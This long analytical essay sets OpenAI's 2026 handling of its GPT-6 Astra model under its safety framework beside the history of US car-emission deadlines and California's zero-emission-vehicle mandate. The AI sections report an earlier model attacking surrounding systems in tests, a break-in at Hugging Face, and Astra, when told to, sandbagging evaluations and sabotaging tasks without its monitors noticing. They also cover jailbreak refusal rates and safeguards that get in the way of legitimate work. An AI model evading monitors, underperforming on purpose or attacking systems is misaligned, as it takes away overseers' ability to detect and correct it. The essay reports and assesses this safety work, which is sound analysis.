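OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covered, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. OpenAI will need this extra computing power for as long as the monitoring continues.

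By November OpenAI had faster ways to stop a model. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops training if monitoring detects that a model has got online. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the instruction.

### How OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It first limited access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access to people defending computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI accepted this and planned to reduce the interruptions later.

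The safeguards against misuse improved, with Astra refusing 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's set of jailbreak attempts for cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59 percent of the time. OpenAI also has other defences, including classifiers and stricter refusals for accounts it considers risky.

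OpenAI also had to guard against Astra attacking something on its own initiative. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and gave models the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The caution was warranted, because a developer that has just had an embarrassing accident will train its next model with that accident in mind.

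An important safeguard, monitoring a model's written reasoning, is weaker for Astra than for Sol. Astra can control its reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that it gave these instructions itself, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But those flags come from monitoring, so a model could also receive fewer of them because it hides its intentions better.

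Several outside organisations tested particular abilities or defences of the system. The security company Irregular examined Astra's cyber abilities, and the nonprofit SecureBio examined its biological knowledge and its refusals. Gray Swan, which tests AI systems against attack, measured its resistance to malicious instructions hidden in other material. The UK AI Security Institute looked at how easily people could monitor it. Under the framework, OpenAI's leaders decide whether the safeguards as a whole are good enough, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee.

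### How much OpenAI had to invent

Much of the work in August applied ordinary security practices, such as isolating untrusted programs, restricting network access and removing unnecessary privileges. AI Lab Watch had noted in 2025 that the framework's security controls for High models included the principle of least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access it needs. OpenAI already rated Sol as High in cybersecurity, so to some extent the company was still working to meet its old standard while it set a new one.

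The Hugging Face break-in was also a failure to apply existing protections. OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for the test, and later concluded from retrospective testing that they would have prevented the incident. OpenAI had good reason to turn them off, because a developer cannot find out how dangerous a model is if the model refuses to attempt harmful tasks. But a test without the usual safeguards needs especially strong containment, which this one lacked.

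OpenAI had to develop other safeguards, mostly by building on known methods. It had already used detectors that monitor a model's internal activity to catch cyber misuse of GPT-5.6. It extended this approach to detect unauthorised actions by the model, connected the detectors to automated investigators and ran the system on a much larger scale. It also used new training techniques to make Astra refuse harmful requests more reliably.

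OpenAI relied on tests of Astra's behaviour and on several imperfect layers of protection. It had no way to rule out that Astra had dangerous goals, and no monitor that the model could not evade. It acknowledged that it needed ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading the model's reasoning. The delay lasted weeks instead of years partly because OpenAI could finish the engineering quickly and decided that the unsolved research problems were not serious enough to prevent release.

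### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI can fairly claim that its framework influenced what it did. It acted before it was sure that Astra was Critical, told the public within a day and accepted a costly delay. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI justified the release by the strength of its own safeguards, not by the framework's escape clause, which allows weaker safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without adequate protection.

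The instruction to "halt further development" is plain, but OpenAI kept developing Astra wherever the work met its new security requirements. OpenAI might argue that the instruction did not apply until it confirmed the finding on 1 September. That would be hard to reconcile with its decision on 7 August to slow development under the framework. According to the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also treats a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule this out. OpenAI did not halt development after confirming the finding either.

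A better defence is that OpenAI had specified the safeguards and so no longer had a reason to halt. OpenAI did not make this argument in its posts of 7 August, 18 August or 1 September, and did not mention the instruction to halt or a completed Critical standard in any of them. The list of controls it published on 7 August might count as a specification. But on 18 August OpenAI wrote that it had defined stronger requirements in the weeks since the break-in, and it was still adding to its monitoring and alignment work.

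The September post comes closest to such a standard. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra for the most serious attacks, and rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. It did not specify how robust or rapid the safeguards must be. OpenAI published these requirements after restarting the large run, and announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release.

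OpenAI had in effect reinterpreted its promise, from a rule that covered the whole model until a standard existed to one that covered each piece of work until that work met the new controls. The change is defensible because a complete halt could have stopped research that made Astra safer, a kind of work that the 2023 framework had expressly allowed but the 2025 instruction did not mention. A halt might also have interfered with the tests that OpenAI needed to find out whether Astra was Critical. Pausing a well-isolated experiment would have done little to reduce the risk.

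Leaving the standard unwritten for so long is harder to defend. OpenAI had known about the gap since April 2025, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. By August it was judging safeguards for a nearly finished model that it wanted to release. OpenAI cleared Astra using the phrase "sufficiently minimize", which AI Lab Watch had warned does not indicate how much assurance is enough.

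AI Lab Watch also advised readers to assume that OpenAI would do whatever its leaders wanted, and doubted that the Safety Advisory Group or the board could stop them. The Astra case does not refute this, since no outsider could have enforced the halt, but it does show that the leaders were willing to accept a delay of several weeks. Mowshowitz observed in 2023 that the framework depended on the company honouring its spirit, and here OpenAI followed the spirit more closely than the text.

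### The standard that is still missing

OpenAI's plans for a replacement have developed slowly. 李 reports in *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准* that on 14 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had begun preparing safety cases before reinforcement learning runs likely to make models much more capable. He distinguished this kind of "pacing" from stopping progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described full safety cases as a "north star" and said the company was still working on a framework for these practices. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained the company's current safeguards. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

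Until OpenAI replaces the 2025 text, the instruction to halt also applies to its other two areas. In biology, Astra scored below all four of OpenAI's current indicators for the Critical level. It came closest on a test of predicting which altered virus shells would package successfully, where its correlation was 0.528 and the provisional threshold was 0.600. Sol had scored 0.529, so OpenAI's models do not seem to be approaching that threshold quickly.

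A model would reach the Critical level for self-improvement if it could act as a superhuman research scientist, or if it caused a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (for example, 4 weeks instead of 20) and kept up that pace for several months. Better sandboxes and network controls would help contain such a model, but they would not show whether OpenAI could trust it to design its successors.

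## What happened to the 1970 US car-emission deadlines?

US carmakers missed every emission deadline that Congress set in 1970. The original limits took effect five years late for hydrocarbons, six for carbon monoxide, and eighteen for nitrogen oxides. But in the 1975 model year, when Congress had wanted much cleaner cars, nearly all the carmakers began fitting catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust before it leaves the tailpipe. Unlike OpenAI with Astra, the carmakers needed someone else's approval for each delay.

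### What Congress ordered

Federal emission limits before 1970 were based on existing technology, which gave carmakers little reason to improve it. In 1967 the secretary of health, education and welfare told senators that the state of the art had "tended to meander along" until regulation sped it up. Two years later the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls, and the companies settled.

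The Clean Air Act Amendments of 31 December 1970 required carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by at least 90 percent from the 1970 limits by model year 1975, and nitrogen oxides by at least 90 percent from 1971 levels by model year 1976. Carbon monoxide is poisonous, and the other two react in sunlight to form smog. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) converted these percentages into limits of 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. A car had to stay within the limits for five years or 50,000 miles, and a company could not sell a model that failed.

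The industry had warned Congress. According to Moore's *The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments*, General Motors' president wrote to Senator Muskie that, as far as the company knew, the goals were not technologically possible in the time allowed. Ford said it might have to stop making cars after 1 January 1975.

Congress let the EPA's administrator suspend the 1975 limits for a single year if four conditions held. The delay had to be essential to the public interest, the carmaker had to have tried in good faith to comply, and it had to show that effective technology was not available. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question, also must not have found that such technology was available. The act allowed a similar one-year suspension for nitrogen oxides, but any longer delay would need a new law.

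### What engineers had in 1970

In a catalytic converter, hot exhaust passes over a metal such as platinum, which speeds up the reactions that turn hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into water and carbon dioxide. Eugene Houdry, whose refining process had made petrol much easier to produce, built a rudimentary converter in the 1950s after he realised that cars were polluting the air of Los Angeles, but carmakers did not adopt it.

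In 1970, carmakers had a method for cutting emissions, the catalytic converter, but it was unproven. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, by the law professor Ann Carlson, describes the remaining problems. The converter did not work with leaded petrol, and nobody had tested it in freezing cold or severe heat, shown that it would last 50,000 miles with ordinary drivers, or built it by the million.

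Suppliers did much of the work on catalytic converters. The chemical companies Engelhard, W.R. Grace and Universal Oil Products worked on catalysts, and Corning, a glassmaker, worked on the ceramic structures that hold them. Engelhard found that a converter could survive if the car ran on unleaded petrol. Carmakers could not supply this fuel themselves, because oil companies made the petrol. In December 1972 the EPA issued a rule to make petrol with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon generally available by 1 July 1974.

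Ford worked closely with Engelhard, while General Motors concentrated on catalysts made from base metals. The EPA preferred precious-metal catalysts. It also suggested that most carmakers had slowed their own progress by not working closely with suppliers.

### The EPA's forecast

Volvo applied for a suspension in March 1972. International Harvester, which made light trucks, and the three big American carmakers followed within weeks. The EPA had 60 days to decide. It held public hearings, subpoenaed other manufacturers and suppliers, and collected results from 500 test cars.

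The 1969 settlement forbade carmakers from sharing research on emission controls, so no one knew how far the technology had advanced. Vinsel argues in *Establishing the State of the Art* that the EPA's assessments and hearings between 1972 and 1975 gave both the agency and the companies this knowledge. METR, by contrast, could study Anthropic's research only with the company's agreement.

Only one test car, Chrysler's number 333, had met both 1975 limits, and only if the EPA left out some bad readings that it blamed on engine faults. No car had met them after 50,000 miles. William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's administrator, nevertheless refused the suspension on 12 May 1972, because his staff predicted that the companies could comply in time.

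To make this prediction, the staff estimated a car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a "deterioration factor". For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars they used a factor of 0.8, which meant that the cars would get cleaner with age. They assumed, among other things, that owners would replace the converter once. The National Academy of Sciences used a factor of 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 at 50,000 miles with the EPA's factor, which is within the limit of 0.41, but 0.75 with the academy's.

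The forecast for General Motors was even shakier. The company had done little testing of precious-metal catalysts, so the EPA took the emissions of a General Motors car with no converter and calculated how much an Engelhard converter would have removed. Most of the data on that converter came from Fords.

### Which mistake would be worse?

The companies took the EPA to court. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, Judge Leventhal (1973) rejected General Motors' broadest argument, that the EPA could consider only technology that already existed when the companies applied. The agency could predict progress, but it had to show that its method of prediction was reliable. The amount of proof required depended on which mistake would do more harm.

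An EPA official, George Allen, had argued at the hearings that it was safer to refuse a delay. If the agency granted one and the technology then turned out to be ready, companies would already have relied on the delay, and it would be too late to keep the original deadline. If the agency refused and nobody could comply, it could relax the limits later.

Leventhal concluded the opposite. A needless delay would do little environmental harm, because 1974 cars already emitted 80 percent less hydrocarbon and 69 percent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. Refusing the delay might even make the air worse, because people would keep their older, dirtier cars for longer if the 1975 models were expensive and tended to stall.

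Wrongly refusing to delay the deadlines, on the other hand, could cause serious economic damage. In theory, the EPA could shut down an industry on which about one in seven American jobs depended, but Leventhal wrote that this authority would "undoubtedly never be exercised". Muskie had told the Senate that he expected Congress to step in if a shutdown looked likely.

A last-minute relaxation was more likely, and Leventhal thought it would unfairly punish Ford, which appeared to be ahead of General Motors. If General Motors could not comply in 1974, the EPA would probably loosen the limits for everyone. Ford would by then have paid to equip its factories for cleaner cars, and those cars would drive worse than General Motors'. This is a weakness in Allen's plan, because a carmaker that expects the EPA to relax the limits for the slowest company has good reason not to get ahead of its rivals.

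The court therefore held that the companies' test results were enough to show the technology was unavailable, unless the EPA could justify its forecast. It sent the case back for a new decision within 60 days and suggested interim limits. Leventhal stressed that he did not support any further delay. He thought a one-year "safety valve" made the 1976 deadline easier to enforce strictly.

Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges should be assessing "dynamometer extrapolations" at all. He would have required the EPA to open its methods to challenge before deciding. He had a good point, because the EPA published its technical analysis more than two months after its decision, too late for anyone to question it at the hearings.

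### Why converters arrived in 1975 anyway

In April 1973 Ruckelshaus suspended the 1975 limits for a year and replaced them with interim standards, one for California and a weaker one for the rest of the country.

| Limit for new cars, in grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 models | 3.4 | 39 |
| Ford's proposal for 1975 | 1.6 | 19 |
| EPA interim standard, national | 1.5 | 15 |
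| EPA interim standard, California | 0.9 | 9 |
| National Academy's proposal, with one converter replacement | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

Federal law lets California set stricter standards than the rest of the country if the EPA grants a waiver. Ruckelshaus granted one, over the carmakers' objections, for a standard they would need converters to meet. He wanted to maintain "continued momentum" towards converters while limiting the risks of introducing a new technology everywhere at once. California was the country's largest car market, so companies could not simply stop selling there and had to get converters into production for 1975.

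The timing of the suspension also helped, because the companies had already spent more than two years on the problem. Carmakers needed about two years to prepare a new model for production, and Ford had told the EPA that it could not add proven new technology to its 1975 cars after 1 November 1973, less than seven months after the suspension. The rule on unleaded petrol stayed in place, so drivers would be able to buy fuel that did not ruin the converter.

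Once companies were making converters for California, they had reasons to use them in other states. Because a converter cleaned the exhaust, engineers could undo some of the engine adjustments that had hurt fuel economy, which mattered much more after oil prices jumped in late 1973. The suspension had removed the original 1975 limits, but carmakers still needed converters. They could have left them off if Ruckelshaus had kept the 1974 limits for another year.

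### The later postponements

Leventhal had hoped a single delay would be enough. Later in 1973 the EPA used its other power to grant a one-year delay, moving the nitrogen oxide limit from 1976 to 1977. In June 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, Congress passed an energy law that moved the original limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide to 1977 and the original limit for nitrogen oxides to 1978.

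The next delay came because tests suggested that the converter could turn sulphur in petrol into a mist of sulphuric acid. In March 1975 Ruckelshaus's successor, Russell Train, used a power in the 1974 law to postpone the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits to 1978. Jongmin Lee's *Engineering the Environment* (2013) describes a dispute inside the EPA over how much responsibility the agency bore for introducing converters and dealing with their side effects.

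By 1976 the carmakers were openly refusing to comply. General Motors' president, Elliott Estes, said that the government could "close the plants, put someone in jail, maybe me", but that the company would build its 1978 cars to the 1977 standards. He was relying on what Leventhal had written three years earlier, that nobody would shut down the industry. In August 1977, shortly before the 1978 models went on sale, Congress amended the act again, delaying the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981. It also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit, starting in 1981, to 1.0 gram per mile, two and a half times the original figure.

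| Pollutant | Original limit (grams per mile) | Original model year | In force at original strictness | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 | 5 years |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 | 6 years |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 | 18 years |

The reasons for delaying the deadlines kept changing, so a company that wanted more time needed a new argument every year or two rather than one that stayed true for the whole decade. In 1973 the question was whether the technology would work. In 1974 Congress was worried about energy, and in 1975 the EPA was worried about acid emissions. The carmakers' boldness had a good deal to do with the 1977 amendments.

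### Why nitrogen oxides took eighteen years

Nitrogen oxides were harder to remove. Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide become harmless when they combine with oxygen, so the converters of 1975 worked best with extra air in the exhaust. But extra air hinders the reaction that makes nitrogen oxides harmless, in which they lose oxygen.

Carmakers could instead make the engine produce less nitrogen oxides by feeding some of the exhaust back into it. But this reduced power, and the National Academy of Sciences thought it could raise fuel use by up to 12 percent. The EPA also found that companies' attempts to lower nitrogen oxides had raised emissions of the other two pollutants.

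The eventual solution was the three-way catalytic converter, which reduces all three pollutants at once. It works only if the engine keeps its mixture very close to an ideal ratio of about 15 parts air to one part fuel. That required an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and electronics to adjust the fuel continuously, neither of which was good enough until the mid-1970s.

The carmakers would have missed the 1976 deadline because of chemistry, but chemistry does not explain the delay until 1994. *The Timing of Technological Innovation* (Zhu, Takeishi and Yonekura, 2006) shows that Japan adopted equivalent limits in 1972, delayed its nitrogen oxide limit of 0.25 grams per kilometre (0.4 grams per mile) by only two years, and then enforced it. Toyota passed the official test in February 1977 and began selling a car with a three-way converter that June, less than a year after Estes had dared the US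 government to jail him. Nissan followed a month later.

Japan held to its date largely because of a different invention, Honda's CVCC engine, which eventually failed. The engine produced less pollution at the source by burning a mixture with much more air than usual. In December 1972 it became the first to pass the EPA's test for the 1975 limits. Toyota and Nissan told the Japanese government that the nitrogen oxide limit was still unfeasible, but the left-wing governments of seven large cities cited Honda's engine as evidence that the big companies were not trying. Takeo Miki became prime minister in December 1974 after a money scandal brought down his predecessor. He had promised clean politics, which made it hard for him to back down on the emission limits. Within weeks his government fixed 1978 as the date.

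The CVCC engine used too much fuel and never met the final nitrogen oxide limit on its own. Zhu and colleagues point out that almost everyone misjudged the technology, since the big carmakers were wrong that the limit was out of reach and the cities were wrong about what Honda's engine proved. Japan's firm deadline still worked, partly because Toyota had been studying catalysts since the late 1960s and the sensors arrived in time. With worse luck, Japan too might have had to postpone its limit or stop car sales.

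American companies might have needed somewhat longer than Japanese ones, because Japanese cars were generally smaller and Japan used a different driving test, but they would not have needed until 1994. According to Zhu and colleagues, cars in California met the original American standards in 1981. The rest of the country waited another thirteen years, mainly because Congress had set a weaker limit and left it in place.

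### Did the law cause the invention?

The best evidence that regulation was needed is that Houdry's converter had existed for more than a decade and no carmaker had put it on the market. Buyers had little reason to ask for one, since each driver would pay the full price of a cleaner car but share the cleaner air with everyone else. Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, wrote in 1970 that customers would not choose to spend more on cleaner cars, so the government had to act. Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* notes that Myers saw himself as speaking for the industry. Equitable Growth also concludes that carmakers were unlikely to have tackled emissions without regulation.

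Patents are a rough measure of the effort. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) reports 2,098 successful applications by companies for emission-control patents between 1970 and 1998. The number per year rose sharply in the early 1970s and began to fall in the middle of the decade. It stayed below fifty until the late 1980s, then rose again as Congress and California prepared new limits. Trivial patents and breakthroughs count equally in these figures, but the pattern fits the history of the regulations well.

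Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, found no statistically significant relationship between patenting and the strictness of the rules, which they measured by the cost of emission equipment. They argue that the 1980s, when no new limits arrived, hid the effect. They base their case instead on individual years, which show unusually high patenting in the 1970s and 1990s after allowing for general trends in car patents. Something else that changed in those years, such as the price of oil, could explain part of this. But a coincidence would have had to happen twice, and in both decades patenting peaked shortly before stricter limits were due.

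The economists David Gerard and Lester Lave emphasise whether companies believed the regulator. In a 2002 paper they compared emission controls with airbags, which another federal agency ordered for 1973. That agency could postpone its own deadlines and did. Carmakers dropped airbags in the 1970s, and in 1988 Chrysler became the first to make them standard. The EPA could grant only short delays, and longer ones required an act of Congress. Lee and colleagues summarise Gerard and Lave as arguing that this made the EPA harder to resist. Lee and colleagues add that the airbag rules also stimulated patents, and that Gerard and Lave paid too little attention to how difficult each technology was.

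The companies did not all respond in the same way. According to a book chapter quoted on the web page *Regulator credibility*, *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005) found that General Motors and Ford invested heavily, and suggested that Chrysler may have held back because it did not expect the EPA to enforce the act. The suggestion about Chrysler is plausible but hard to reconcile with the court record, in which a Chrysler car came closest to meeting the limits and Leventhal judged the company to be nearer to Ford than to General Motors.

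The law very probably brought the catalytic converter to market years earlier than demand from buyers would have, though the basic idea was Houdry's. In 1990 a House committee wrote of technology forcing that "the theory worked", which Moore quotes with approval. Moore was not a neutral observer, having spent eleven years as counsel to the Senate committee responsible for the act, but the long-run figures support him. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, calculate that new American vehicles emit over 99 percent less air pollution per mile than new vehicles did when standards began in 1967.

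### Were the deadlines a mistake?

Critics at the time thought Congress had chosen an impossible date for political reasons. The Nixon administration had proposed the same limits for 1980. Downing and Brady's *Implementing the Clean Air Act* (1978) repeats a claim that Senate staff moved the date to 1975 so that Muskie would look tougher on pollution. The claim should be treated with some caution because it came from an informant at the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry group. Downing and Brady called the act "brinkmanship" and found it odd that carmakers had taken it seriously, since they believed no government would carry out the threat.

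They were right about the threat, as Estes demonstrated. But the carmakers took the act seriously for several years, when it mattered most, because none of them could be sure in 1971 that the EPA would give way, or that it would do so before a competitor had a car that passed. The threat was enough to start the research, even though nobody would have carried it out in the end.

Another objection is that the short deadline favoured the wrong technology. Congress had hoped that carmakers would study new kinds of engine. But they had less than five years to comply and had invested billions of dollars in their existing engines, so they concentrated on adding catalytic converters to those. In 1973 the National Academy of Sciences called the converter the "most disadvantageous" option for cost, fuel economy, maintenance and durability, and praised Honda's engine. It also warned that the schedule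 could make it harder for the industry to develop something better.

Toyota licensed the CVCC design, the academy's preferred alternative, but soon gave it up, and Honda itself eventually switched to converters. Mazda's rotary engine, another candidate, used too much fuel. In 2006 the three-way converter was still the dominant way to clean a petrol engine's exhaust, so the companies seem to have picked the right device. However, nobody funded ten years of serious work on a completely different engine, so it is impossible to know what one might have achieved.

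The hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980, the year the administration had wanted, and the carbon monoxide limit took effect a year later. Under Congress's 1975 deadline, Americans still got five years of cars that were much cleaner than the 1974 models, though not as clean as the law had promised. If the deadline had been 1980, carmakers would have had little reason to put converters on their cars in 1975, and they might well have won postponements of that date too.

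## What happened to California's requirement to sell zero-emission cars?

Twenty years after Congress set its emission limits, California told the largest carmakers to start selling cars that emitted nothing. These cars had to make up 2 percent of their sales in the state from 1998, 5 percent from 2001 and 10 percent from 2003, although no battery at the time could power a car that many people would want to buy. The state cancelled the first two steps and let companies meet most of the third with hybrids and very clean petrol cars. Electric cars did not pass 10 percent of sales until 2021, even counting plug-in hybrids. California then set much higher targets for a technology that now worked, and in 2025 Congress took away its permission to enforce them.

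### The 1990 rule

Staff at the California Air Resources Board, which regulates the state's air pollution, had studied battery cars in the late 1980s and found them unpromising. In January 1990, General Motors unveiled the Impact, an electric two-seater that could reach 60 miles per hour in eight seconds and travel 124 miles on a charge. Its chairman, Roger Smith, said the company was about two-thirds of the way to a car it could sell.

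*The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate* (Collantes and Sperling, 2008), which draws on about 50 interviews, traces the requirement to Don Drachand, who ran the board's motor-vehicle division. (Sperling joined the board in 2007.) Drachand had noticed that petrol cars polluted more as they aged, whereas an electric car would stay clean. Test-driving the Impact impressed him and his staff more than Smith's speech did. State law did not let them choose a technology, so they wrote the rule for "zero emission" vehicles, but everyone expected carmakers to use batteries.

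Lead-acid batteries, the usual type at the time, stored about 35 watt-hours per kilogram, compared with about 2,000 for petrol. Drachand's staff knew this was not enough. They expected the electronics industry and the rule itself to lead to a much better battery. They estimated that an electric car would cost $1,350 more than a petrol one, or at most $3,500 more, but did not study how many people would buy one. Andrew Wortman, a board member with an industry background, warned that owners would have to spend $3,000 to $4,000 on new batteries every 15 months. He proposed dropping the requirement, but nobody seconded him.

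The board was confident partly because carmakers had called earlier limits impossible and then met them with catalytic converters. Collantes and Sperling think it underestimated how much the two cases differed in cost, technical difficulty and appeal to buyers. The difference in appeal mattered most. Every new car had to meet the 1970s limits, so buyers could not choose a dirtier one. Under the 1990 rule, carmakers had to find customers who preferred an electric car to a petrol one. One industry interviewee complained that the board was "mandating the way the customers would have to behave".

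Carmakers nevertheless put up little resistance in 1990. The requirement was a small part of a large package, most of which would affect them sooner, and the board would review it every two years. General Motors' senior managers expected to negotiate the percentages down later. The board adopted the rule easily, partly because the companies doubted that it would last. A board official told Collantes that adopting a standard was 40 percent of the fight and keeping it was 60 percent.

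### The battery panels

Before its 1996 review, the board asked a panel of independent experts whether batteries would be ready. The panel reported in December 1995 that advanced batteries were unlikely to be available in the quantities or at the costs needed to meet the early sales requirements. By then, oil companies and carmakers were also lobbying against the rule. The board cancelled the requirements for 1998 to 2002 but kept the 10 percent requirement for 2003. In return, the seven largest carmakers agreed to put more than 1,800 electric cars with advanced batteries on California's roads between 1998 and 2000.

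A second panel visited the leading battery developers and carmakers, most of which gave it confidential information. *Advanced Batteries for Electric Vehicles* (Anderman, Kalhammer and MacArthur, 2000) reported the panel's findings.

| Battery | Use in 2000 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-acid | Some electric cars on sale | Half the car's weight or more for a range of 75 to 100 miles |
| Nickel-metal hydride | More than 1,000 cars in California | $9,500 to $13,000 each in the quantities needed for 2003 |
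| Lithium-ion | A limited number of cars | Lasted only two to four years, with unresolved safety problems |
| Lithium-metal polymer | Laboratory cells | Probably at least seven or eight years from sale |

Nickel-metal hydride batteries worked well and might last ten years. But the panel estimated that advanced batteries would be $7,000 to $9,000 too expensive for an electric car to match a petrol car's lifetime cost. The board had set a fine of $5,000 for each zero-emission car a company failed to supply. This looked ample when the board expected an electric car to cost at most $3,500 extra. By 2000, a carmaker that had to absorb the whole difference would have lost less money by paying the fine.

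The panel thought a breakthrough large enough to change these costs was unlikely for six to eight years. That forecast was quite accurate. Tesla's first car, which ran on lithium-ion batteries, reached customers in 2008, and Nissan launched the Leaf in 2010. The panel's forecast was much more accurate than the board's had been in 1990, and it gave the board a better basis for a decision than the carmakers' complaints did.

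However, a panel's forecast of how fast a technology will improve can affect how fast it does improve. Anderman and colleagues report that several important battery programmes had closed, largely because their sponsors doubted there would be a market for the batteries they could make. The rule was the main reason to expect any market. If a pessimistic report leads a regulator to relax its rule, sponsors have even less reason to continue, and progress may slow further. The Public Policy Institute of California, a research organisation, concluded that the board's repeated changes sent businesses uncertain signals about demand and may have slowed innovation.

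### Credits for cars that still burned petrol

The board had always let companies trade credits, so one that sold more electric cars than required could sell its surplus credits to one that sold too few. In November 1998 it began giving partial credits to some cars with exhaust emissions, as Salon, Sperling and Friedman (1999) describe in *California's Partial ZEV Credits And LEV II Program*. A petrol car could earn 0.2 credits if it met the state's strictest exhaust standard, let no fuel vapour escape, and had an emissions warranty for 15 years or 150,000 miles. Large carmakers could use these credits for six of the ten percentage points due in 2003, but the other four still had to come from cars with no emissions.

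In 2001 the board let carmakers meet half of those four points with hybrids and other advanced cars. It also multiplied the credits for electric cars introduced early. The California Air Resources Board (2026) records that after these changes, carmakers together had to produce only 4,450 to 15,450 zero-emission vehicles from 2003. But the board also raised the later requirement, from 10 percent to 16 percent by 2018.

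General Motors and DaimlerChrysler sued anyway. The board had made the rule easier to meet by giving credits for hybrids, but it based some of those credits on fuel economy, and only the federal government may set fuel-economy standards. The companies did not have to make hybrids, but in June 2002 a federal judge found that the other options cost so much more that the rule in effect required hybrids. He blocked the whole 2001 version for the 2003 and 2004 model years.

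Another lawsuit concerned "neighborhood electric vehicles", small cars with a top speed of 25 miles per hour. Those from the 2001 and 2002 model years could earn four times the normal credit, and the companies disputed the deadline for getting them onto the road. The board worried that a carmaker could save up enough of these credits to avoid making any other kind of electric car for years, so it limited how many a company could use later.

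The California Air Resources Board's *Updated Informative Digest* explains how the board rewrote the rule in 2003. The board removed every reference to fuel economy, delayed the percentage requirements until 2005, and gave companies a second way to comply. Battery costs had not fallen much since 2001, so the board put more hope in hydrogen fuel cells, which generate a car's electricity on board. Companies that chose the new option would together make about 250 fuel-cell cars by 2008, then 2,500, 25,000 and 50,000 in three later stages. Each company could meet the rest of its zero-emission requirement with hybrids.

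In the California Air Resources Board's *ARB Modifies Zero Emission Vehicle Regulation* (2003), board chairman Alan Lloyd called the mandate "the most powerful idea and the most motivating force" the board had ever unleashed on the vehicle sector.

### How to comply without selling a battery car

Suppose a large carmaker sold 100,000 cars in California in the 2006 model year. The original rule would have required 10,000 of them to be zero-emission. Under the first of the two routes adopted in 2003, the company needed 10,000 credits, which it could earn as follows.

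| Type of car | Credits per car | Cars sold | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very clean petrol | 0.2 | 30,000 | 6,000 |
| Hybrid with a medium-power motor | 0.6 | 3,334 | 2,000 |
| Hydrogen fuel-cell | 40 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Battery electric | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 33,384 | 10,000 |

The carmaker would meet a 10 percent requirement with 50 zero-emission cars, or 0.05 percent of its sales, if they ran on fuel cells. It would need 200 if they were full-size battery cars. Under the second compliance route, it would make only its share of the 250 fuel-cell cars, spread over four years. The same 30,000 very clean petrol cars would still earn 6,000 credits a year, and about 6,700 hybrids could supply nearly all of the other 4,000.

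In 2006 the board gave a fuel-cell car four times as many credits as a battery car, although neither emits anything from the exhaust, because it considered the fuel-cell car's long range and fast refuelling promising. This is a reasonable use of credits when the aim is to develop new technology, but it makes the headline percentage a poor guide to what companies will put on the road. It also requires the regulator to predict which technology will succeed, and the board's prediction in 2003 was wrong.

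### Electric cars become marketable

Fuel cells fell behind schedule too. In 2008 the board reduced one stage of the requirement from 25,000 fuel-cell cars to 7,500 zero-emission cars of any kind, and let carmakers make up most of the difference with plug-in hybrids. Meanwhile, batteries had improved. According to UC Davis' *A brief history of California ZEV Policy*, the industry began to commit seriously to the requirement with the launches of the Tesla Roadster, the Nissan Leaf and the Chevrolet Volt, a plug-in hybrid. Changes in the European Union and China later led carmakers to invest much more.

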